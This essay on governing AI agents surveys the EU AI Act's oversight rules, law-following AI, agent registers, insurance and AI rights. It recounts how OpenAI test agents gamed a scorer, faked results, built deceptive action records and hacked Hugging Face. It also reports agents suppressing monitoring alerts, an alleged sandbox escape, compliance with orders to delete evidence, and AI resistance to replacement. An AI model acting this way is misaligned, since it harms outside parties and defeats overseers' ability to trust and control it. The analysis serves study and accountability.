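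The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting because employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the platform rules. A law passed quickly may also leave some workers worse off. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, quoted in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the directive to weaken labour protections in other sectors.

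The EU's AI Act will extend human oversight to many employers that aren't platforms. It classes AI systems used for recruitment, dismissal, monitoring and some kinds of task allocation as high-risk. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It specifically mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse a system's output.

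A 2026 amendment postponed this duty for employment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Unlike the directive for platforms, the duty will not require a person to make every dismissal decision. A warehouse could therefore let a system suspend workers automatically if people are able to override it, unless the GDPR or national employment law prevents this.

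## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model host Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI's staff could stop the test whenever they chose, so they already had the power to overrule the agents, which European law is meant to give people over software that manages workers. OpenAI named itself as the operator within days, unlike the anonymous person behind the agent at matplotlib. It was less clear what anyone could make OpenAI do about the break-in, or whether that would help Hugging Face.

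### What the agents were told to do

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to break in and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company runs such tests before releasing a model, to find out what the model can do and which safeguards it needs. OpenAI first turns off some of the usual protections, because it would learn little about a model's ability to attack if the model refused to try. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without access to the internet.

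Two models were involved. One was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never meant to release. It did most of what followed. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with more safeguards.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the test's designers had mistakenly included program weaknesses that an attacker couldn't use to get in.

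### What they did

The fullest account of the agents' conduct is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, sent two people to OpenAI, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, supplied a third.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a message board on a service that OpenAI ran for its agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the board over the next five days. Their messages were mostly questions and requests at first, and later mostly about ways to cheat. The agents divided up the work, and one coordinator handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments while it was active.

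On 10 July, agents began looking for a way to reach private data at Hugging Face, and on 11 July they got into its servers. About 700 took part. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent soon joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded four private collections of code and gained access to credentials for Hugging Face's own systems. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not discover, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

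Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to cybersecurity tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company reported no effect on other customers' models or data.

### What they were after

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that they searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test, and Hugging Face's own investigators had also thought the agents were looking for the answers.

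The agents broke into Hugging Face because they hoped that other test runs stored there would reveal how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check the record of each agent's actions and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They therefore needed a record that looked honest as well as a correct flag. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had no reason to look for a genuine solution.

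As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.

Hugging Face could see which files the agents opened, but an agent looking for answers and one looking for clues about the scoring would open much the same files. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence of their aims but not conclusive. A summary by the Redwood investigator, Greenblatt (2026), lists other reasons the agents gave, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and getting credentials they could share. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. It missed some of the tampering, including some by the agent that had founded the board.

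The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the board's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their "peers". At least one agent described the activity as malicious and declined to join, in a passage that a reader quotes under the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

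Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something about the scorer, which seems to support Törnberg's view that the group had come to share objectives beyond its assigned tasks. But the volunteers may have given up less than it appears, because the agents that recruited them looked for ones with little left to lose and told one of them that it would sacrifice no "scoring value".

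At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked results, all of them small tests that were easy to notice. METR found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt adds that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is reassuring about their motives but less helpful to investigators, who have to rely on the same records regardless of whom the agents meant to fool.

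### A score that left out Hugging Face

OpenAI's examiners used the scores to judge how capable each model was. Suppose a fifth of the tasks are impossible and an agent can solve three quarters of the rest. Without cheating, it scores 60 per cent. If it finds a cheat that works on every task, it scores 100 per cent, and so does a much weaker agent that reads about the cheat on the message board. The examiners then can't tell from the scores which model needs stronger safeguards.

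ExploitGym gave credit only for getting the flag, although the examiners would want to know if a task was impossible. An agent that reported an impossible task, as the coding agents in Gomez's study reported faulty tests, would have served the examiners' purpose better than one that got the flag.

The score did not account for Hugging Face's interests. The company wanted to keep its code private and its servers under its own control, but an agent lost no marks for violating either interest. A student who broke into a neighbouring school to study the marking scheme would risk punishment beyond a bad mark. As in the example of the robot and the vase, the score left out something people cared about, but here the harm fell on an outside organisation.

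The examiners wanted to know whether their models could break into defended systems. They found out when the models broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

Repairing the impossible tasks would remove the motive METR found, but the next test will have some other fault, and outsiders would still depend on the test environment staying isolated. OpenAI says the guardrails around its commercial products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but the test ran without them. Some of these guardrails have to be off during such a test because they would stop the model from showing what it can do, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not interfere.

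### The warnings in May and June

OpenAI's staff received alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up OpenAI's report as an admission that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By late May, an internal team had seen both this messaging and unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

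A second alarm followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the service they were using. This time the staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The staff took it offline, repaired it and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

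The delay may also have meant that agents began the July test already inclined to look for a message board. OpenAI notes that agents running on the research model had trained while the earlier board existed. If using the board helped them complete tasks, training could have rewarded it. This is an inference, and METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

On 27 June, people with the authority to stop the software looked at what it was doing and let it continue. A rule requiring them to stop the test after any unexplained contact between agents would have left less to their judgment.

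### How Hugging Face found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The company had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July, OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its research systems. While investigating, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The attack had been over for a week when Hugging Face learned who was responsible, and its own announcement had helped OpenAI make the connection.

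Hugging Face did much of the work of responding to the break-in itself. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for the investigation, but their guardrails could not distinguish responding to an attack from carrying one out. It switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, reconstructed about 17,600 logged events, and rebuilt the affected servers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models, which should help if there is another attack.

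When AI executives demanded more details, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement.

### Outside investigators

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that an independent investigation should cover the agents' reasoning, any attempts to deceive people, whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

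The investigators spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and answered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI limited them to events up to 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says so.

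The outside investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. They were also under a less obvious pressure because they hoped to be invited back. METR says it knew that developers might not call in outsiders after future incidents, and that this risk affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

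The investigators' access also improved during the work. The first visit was meant to be the only one, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. It eventually gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They could not run the research model themselves, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too.

These investigators started work after the damage was done. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company continuously, might have seen the alert of 27 June and asked why the test was still running. But the company could limit this evaluator to seven questions too, unless the evaluator had a right to see such alerts and someone outside the company to report them to.

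### Pauses

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI also suspended some other training for two weeks. Anthropic paused some of its training too, as Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*.

A company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume. A pause in August protects whoever the next agent might have attacked, but it doesn't undo the damage to the servers that Hugging Face had to rebuild in July.

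Whether OpenAI used the time well is disputed. California alleges that on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems reportedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before people stepped in. If this is accurate, detection was much faster than in July, when it took days.

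### What the states can demand

In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI in a letter to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter doesn't require a company to hand anything over, but destroying evidence after receiving one can count heavily against the company in court.

California went further at the end of September, when its Department of Justice announced an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information that a court can enforce (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

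According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks. The other alleged victims include RubyGems, a library of software packages, and the Wikimedia Foundation. In June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, agents allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the complaint describes access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. The people whose records are in such databases had even less connection to the test than Hugging Face did. They can't check the server logs, so they depend on OpenAI to tell their government about a breach and on their government to tell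 them.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. It also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return money or property it acquired through unfair competition. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), about the value of the free model access that METR's investigators used. The state may count violations differently,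 but an order to change its testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Hugging Face has already paid for some of that protection, and civil penalties would not reimburse it because they go to the government. An order requiring OpenAI to test more safely would protect Hugging Face and everyone else in future. To recover what the July break-in cost it, Hugging Face would probably have to settle with OpenAI or sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

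### Invitation or compulsion

The best argument for voluntary arrangements is how quickly this one worked. METR and OpenAI agreed on terms eight days after the public announcement, and the investigators began work the same day. They published their findings a month before California served its subpoena. A company that expected a lawsuit might have let its lawyers answer the questions, and outsiders might never have read the agents' reasoning.

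The lawsuit strengthens this argument in one respect. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

An outside investigation that depends on a company's goodwill covers only what the company agrees to show. OpenAI's agreement with METR did not cover the safeguards that had failed. If the complaint is right about the 80 incidents, the public knew of about a third of them and learned of the rest only through a state investigation. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If so, relying on companies to invite outsiders in after each incident would be unwise.

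One reader of the report on LessWrong wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash in the United States, by law if necessary. The board does not need an airline's permission to investigate, and it decides what to publish. American law also keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers may use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would give companies less reason to fear a frank investigation. Hugging Face could then use the investigators' record of what the agents did in court, but it would have to make its own case that OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June.

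## Proposals to bind agents by law and by designed institutions

California sued OpenAI four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Several legal scholars want the law to prevent such damage by requiring developers to build agents that refuse to act illegally. Other proposals would make every agent traceable to a responsible person, or create institutions in which agents review and judge each other's work. Most of these ideas have not been put into practice, although researchers have begun to test how well agents obey rules.

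### Agents that refuse illegal orders

A law-following AI works loyally for its principal but refuses to break the law, even on the principal's orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that suits its principal. A henchman can still be very careful to obey some laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would be far worse for him than a late delivery.

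Suppose a landlord tells her AI agent to keep the €500 deposits of 40 departing tenants, €20,000 in total, by inventing cleaning bills. If one tenant in ten sues, and the court makes her repay the deposit plus the same amount again, she pays out €4,000 and keeps €16,000. She would lose money only if more than half of the tenants sued. A henchman would send the bills, though it might skip a tenant who is a lawyer and so more likely to sue. A law-following agent would refuse to invent the bills, however few tenants were likely to sue, but would still deduct the cost of a door that a tenant had really broken.

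A human assistant might also refuse, out of decency or fear of prosecution, or might later testify against the landlord. O'Keefe and colleagues expect an AI henchman to lack these motives. They worry most about governments, because officials are often immune from lawsuits and subordinates who refuse orders are an important check. In one scenario, a president secretly orders a team of military agents to kill an election rival.

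### Duties without personhood

The law normally imposes duties on people and on organisations such as companies, which it treats as legal persons. O’Keefe and colleagues propose that it also impose duties on AI agents, as "legal actors". The law would attribute an agent's actions to the agent itself, but would not necessarily give it rights.

O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties because agents can read a law and change their behaviour accordingly. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could notice that someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Rights and duties don't always go together. A baby, for example, has many rights and hardly any duties. Having many duties and hardly any rights is much rarer, and the one historical example they give is slavery, which they reject as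 a model.

Such a duty is useful even though an agent has no money to pay a fine. Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. If the landlord's agent has no duties, it can't have wronged the tenants, so a court has to find fault with the landlord herself. That is easy if she ordered the false bills, but harder if she only asked for more income and the agent thought of the bills on its own.

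Fraud also requires intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that such concepts don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that to intend an end is largely to be disposed to do what furthers it. An agent that bills tenants for cleaning that never happened, but skips those most likely to sue, behaves as a person who intended fraud would. A court could rely on that behavior without deciding whether the agent has an inner life.

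Katalina Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that the proposal draws heavily on the existing law of agency, under which human agents remain accountable for their own violations. Because AI agents can't be sent to prison as human agents can, the pressure to comply would have to fall on the people who build and use them. O'Keefe and colleagues consider damages after an agent breaks the law, compulsory tests before deployment, and a right for victims to cancel contracts that an agent tricked them into. They favour compulsory tests most strongly for AI agents used by governments and are unsure what the law should require of private firms.

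### Vague laws, unjust laws and who interprets them

Suppose the landlord may deduct money for damage but not for ordinary wear, and a tenant leaves after four years with a bare patch in the carpet. The agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but that reading might be eccentric. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The prediction must leave out certain facts, such as whether the agent could hide evidence or bribe a judge. Predicting court decisions also doesn't help with rules that never reach a court, including many that bind governments.

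If an agent predicts that a landlord has a 70 per cent chance of winning a claim, someone still has to decide whether that is high enough for the agent to make it. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents take some legal risk. An agent that dropped every doubtful claim would cost landlords money that tenants owe them, whereas a human landlord can make the claim and let the tenant object.

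The agent's interpretation also matters more than one landlord's because, if 100,000 landlords use agents on the same model, one reading of "ordinary wear" applies to all their tenants before any judge has considered it. O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the opposite problem, that a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once and expose that judge to enormous pressure. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the government's AI agents to refuse to follow one.

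Unjust laws are a more basic problem. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to the values of AI developers because elected legislatures have more legitimacy than a few companies. This is a good argument in a democracy, but it gives no reason to build agents that enforce a dictator's decrees. They think even democratic legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, so they would concentrate on core rules, such as constitutional law, the main criminal laws and the basic duties not to injure others. They also don't object to agents that reason morally, so an agent could refuse an order that was legal but cruel.

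Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars, adds that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Legislators may have written some rules assuming that officials would rarely apply them. The workshop also discussed discrimination, since a model that has learned that men commit more violent crime might refuse a man a request that it would grant a woman.

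Agents that follow the law could still do a great deal of harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that lawmakers wrote existing laws for people, so those laws may permit acts that are harmless only because people do them slowly. For example, no law stops a booking assistant from reserving every table in town.

### Whether agents obey the law today

Agents' knowledge of the law has improved quickly. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 got no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But an agent that knows a rule may still break it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and carried on.

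In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a simulated chief executive told agents to delete messages that recorded fraud and violence. Each model was tested ten times. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always complied, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and Grok-4 refused half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, and Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. Newer models have replaced several of these, so the ranking may be out of date, but the refusals show that developers can produce models that refuse such an order.

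Agents also break laws when nobody asks them to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents harmless requests that they could fulfil legally or illegally under EU law. Supplying the text of the relevant regulation improved compliance but didn't make it complete. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) compared agents with people and found similar rates of copyright violation under neutral instructions. When the researchers told both to respect intellectual property, the agents were substantially more likely than the people to choose protected material. Pressure from users led to many more violations.

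Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* and found that compliance differed by as much as 46 percentage points under identical conditions. Some models treated a regulation as binding whatever its wording, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the text didn't sound like a command. Money, demands from managers, pressure from employees and the example of others each caused large failures of compliance. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' accounts of their training predicted how well a model would comply. A firm that wants a law-following agent therefore has to test the model it plans to use, and can't rely on writing the rule into the instructions.

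### Finding the person behind an agent

Even an agent that followed every law could have written most of MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, because insulting someone is usually legal. The invented details might have counted as defamation, but Shambaugh didn't know whom to sue. Identifiers, registers, liability and insurance would each have changed a different part of the case.

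An ID is a credential that an agent presents when it deals with others. Alan Chan and colleagues propose such IDs, and O'Keefe and colleagues build on the proposal, suggesting that an ID could also certify that the agent has passed a test of obedience to the law. Matplotlib could have rejected contributions from agents without an ID. But an ID is of little use to Shambaugh unless someone can match it to a person.

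*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent register that links every agent to at least one identified legal person. Existing protocols can confirm that an agent has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. With a register, Shambaugh or GitHub could have reached the operator on the first day. The register need not publish names. Similarly, anyone can read a car's number plate, but in many countries only certain authorities may look up the owner.

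Liability would have given the operator a reason to read the posts before publication instead of telling the agent to stop asking. Courts don't always need new law to impose liability. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. However, a lawsuit takes time and money, and an operator with no assets has little to lose from one.

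Insurance could ensure there is money to pay the victim, and it might also make operators more careful. Suppose a careful operator's agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing €100,000 of damage, and a careless operator's has a 5 per cent chance. An insurer that can tell them apart charges €1,000 and €5,000, leaving aside its own costs and profit. The careless operator can then save €4,000 a year in premiums by adding monitoring that costs €1,500. If the insurer can't tell them apart and has equal numbers of each, it charges everyone €3,000, and being careful doesn't lower anyone's premium.

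Some workshop participants suspected that AI insurance would resemble the second case. According to the report, insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have led firms to improve their security much, and it is too early to say whether insurers will gather better data about AI. Others were more optimistic that courts could adapt the rules on employers and companies. Few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

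None of these measures works on operators who stay outside the system, such as criminals who would not register or insure their agents. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a fictional agent that criminals place on a chat server for cryptocurrency investors. The agent finds a 16-year-old who has turned $1,000 into more than $100,000, threatens to send faked images of him to everyone he knows, and collects $90,000.

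A register therefore needs other parties to turn unregistered agents away. Blycha and colleagues want registration to become a condition of taking part in the economy. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents refuse to deal with agents that lack a certificate, and that specialised AI chips might one day block them from running. But a website can exclude unregistered agents only if it can recognise them as agents. One suspected agent on Wikipedia used connections that appeared to come from private homes, and the one in Fedora's bug tracker worked under a real contributor's name.

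### A journal where reviews pay for submissions

Törnberg asks which institutional rules would make a whole population of agents useful and accountable. He takes seven principles from research on institutions and on how groups arrive at knowledge, and applies them to agents that do science.

| Principle | What it means for a research journal |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Those who submit papers must also review |
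| Accountable authority | Editors earn their positions through good decisions, and others can appeal |
| Separate functions | One decision concerns whether a paper is sound, another how much attention it deserves |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers have different operators and, if possible, run on different models |
| Criticism and correction | Replications and challenges earn rewards, and the record can change |
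| Human direction | People set research priorities and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| Learning and adaptation | Researchers compare rules by experiment, and people revise them |

Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal for research agents that implements the first five. Its rules are in a constitution that software can read, and a public log records what everyone does.

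Suppose an agent has analysed published test data and claims that a cheap additive makes batteries last longer. Törnberg's principles might apply to its paper as follows, using invented numbers. Each paper needs three reviews and an editorial decision, so submitting one requires four credits. The agent earns one credit for each adequate review or decision, so it must first complete four of these tasks for other papers. An operator who wants to submit 50 papers must supply 200 reviews or decisions. Agents can write as fast as they like, because each submission is matched by the amount of reviewing and editorial work it needs.

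The editor picks three reviewers from other operators, and each records a verdict before seeing the other two verdicts. One reviewer notices that the batteries with the additive were newer than the rest. The agent repeats the analysis with batteries of the same age, finds a smaller effect and corrects the paper. The editor accepts it because the evidence now supports the claim. The battery industry's likely interest affects only how prominently the paper appears. If the editor had rejected it, the operator could have appealed to someone independent.

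A year later, another agent fails to find the effect in new data and earns a reward for reporting this. The paper stays in the record, but the journal lowers the standing of its claim and links the correction to later papers that relied on it.

The credits have a weakness, since an agent can produce a superficial review as easily as a superficial paper. Törnberg suggests that reviewers also review the reviews. If they checked all three reviews, the battery paper would use seven credits instead of four. Checking a random sample would use fewer credits but would miss some bad reviews.

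### Separate powers, a court and a legal check

In the working paper *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (March 2026), Ruan objects to agents that plan their own work, carry it out and then judge the result. Ruan would divide these tasks among three branches. For a payment between two countries, a legislative branch would write the limits into smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that apply their terms automatically. Other agents would carry out the payment in a sealed part of the computer. An adjudicating branch would check the result before any money moved, and could pass a dispute to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation whose members make decisions under rules built into software. Participants would put down deposits and lose them for misconduct.

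Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which has a financial interest in the design because these deposits would be paid in its digital token. He acknowledges that the design needs more theoretical work on when participants would accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, April 2026) covers agents that interact across the whole internet. It borrows a theory from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and pass on its values. The paper divides each of these tasks into four, which gives sixteen institutions, including a legislature, a judiciary and a body that enforces membership rules. In this design, human values limit the rules, which in turn limit what agents may do in the economy.

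Ruan used this scheme as a checklist for OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist. He found at most 19 per cent of the 64 functions, or about 12, and no coordination among the institutions. The result is a useful list of what OpenClaw lacks, but it doesn't show whether adding the missing functions would make its agents behave better.

Blycha and colleagues keep more of the existing legal system. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, the register links each agent to machine-readable legal documents, and software checks every act against them as it happens. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent may spend up to €10,000 per order on "suitable" office chairs. The software can block an order for €12,000 by comparing two numbers, but it has to interpret the word "suitable" to decide whether a chair qualifies. This raises some of the same difficulties as the worn carpet. The responsible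 person can also revoke the agent's authority, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch.

| Design | Who makes the rules | Who judges | Where disputes go | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg's principles | People set the goals, and a constitution sets the procedures | Agents as reviewers and editors | Independent appeal | Priorities, acceptable risks and operators' responsibility |
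| Ruan's three branches | A legislative branch | A separate adjudicating branch | Judicial DAO | Government of the agent society, in Ruan's intention |
| Ruan's sixteen institutions | A legislature | A judiciary | The judiciary | The values that limit all other rules |
| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | Legislatures, courts and the parties to contracts | Software, at each act | Existing courts | Legal responsibility and the power to revoke |

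MoltJournal is in operation, but Törnberg only proposes experiments and reports no results. Ruan's cross-border payment is a worked example on paper. Blycha and colleagues' open questions include empirical validation and who should govern the register. The governance graph has better evidence behind it than any of these designs because researchers have tested it in simulated markets.

### Copies, penalties and shared mistakes

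A banned agent can return as a copy, so Törnberg's credits belong to operators with lasting identities, and Blycha and colleagues attach responsibility to legal persons. Ruan's deposits could also help, since a thousand copies would need a thousand deposits. One person can still set up ten companies, and someone who steals an agent's credentials can act in its name. According to Ruan, a data breach at Moltbook, the social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million agent access keys. Moltbook had 770,000 registered agents, but only about 12 per cent were active in a three-week period.

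Agents may also be indifferent to penalties, which Törnberg treats as an open question for experiments. Okamoto and colleagues found that low penalties made some models break the rules while others obeyed regardless, which suggests that the answer varies by model. If the operator loses the deposit or the credits, the agent's reaction matters less, as long as the operator cares enough to supervise it. Ruan expects some agents to treat institutions as obstacles to get around, and wants designers to plan for them from the start. His design lists what a society of agents needs, and he doesn't claim that agents will cooperate with it.

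Judges may make the same mistakes as the agents they judge. Törnberg proposes choosing reviewers that run on different models and recording which model produced each judgement, so that others can trace errors the models share. This should help with mistakes that come from one company's training. It may help less with other mistakes, since mixing models did little to stop agents from dividing the simulated markets. Ruan's separate branches don't prevent shared mistakes by themselves, since all three could run on one model, as Claudius and its manager did in Anthropic's shop.

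A large operator could also capture the institution. If editorial positions go to those with the best record, an operator that supplies 60 per cent of the reviews may end up with most of the editors. Törnberg warns of this and relies on public records, independent appeals and reviewers from different operators. If a paper's three reviewers come from three operators, the largest operator controls at most one of the reviews, but it might still control the editor who chooses the reviewers. Ruan would place overseers in different institutions from those they oversee and tax participants that become too dominant.

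The experiments Törnberg proposes could show how well such measures work, because researchers would plant known errors in some of the papers. A dominant operator could appoint the editors of one journal while those of another were chosen by lot, and researchers could count the planted errors each journal published.

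## The proposal to give AI systems contract and property rights

Registers, insurance and law-following agents all place duties on AI agents or on the people who run them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose to begin instead by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. Their aim is to protect humans, so their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

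### Two sides with reasons to attack

The argument concerns future AI systems whose goals conflict at least partly with human goals. These systems reason strategically, predicting what others will do and planning accordingly. Their abilities fall within a wide range around the human level. Rights would make little difference for systems far outside that range, because people can turn off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one could overpower humanity at little risk to itself.

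Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and courts and police would support the company. The system can't pursue its goals if it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist, as models have done in tests where they faced replacement. The company benefits from the replacement, but anyone who might come to the company's aid shares the risk of retaliation.

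Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between humans and AI as a two-player game with illustrative payoffs, in which each side can either attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while the AI attacks by permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals. Each side has a reason to make its attack final, because a surviving opponent could strike back.

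| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one with Ada's and Bo's restaurant bookings, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each. But unlike Ada and Bo, who can play again the next Saturday, a side that loses this game can't play again.

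Salib and Goldstein assume in the table that a successful attacker can take over the other side's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking first is better than having to defend. They acknowledge that other payoffs would produce other games, such as chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why threats and protection fall short

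Outlawing attacks and punishing them would do little to deter the AI in this game, because it already expects humans to delete it if they can, and no court can threaten it with anything worse. Law-following agents avoid this problem because their developers train them to obey the law, but Salib and Goldstein consider what happens if that training fails.

A right not to be deleted would give the AI something to lose, but its owner could still make it work almost entirely for human purposes, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. In their example, the right is worth 1,500 to the AI when it obeys, and humans get 1,500 less.

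| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
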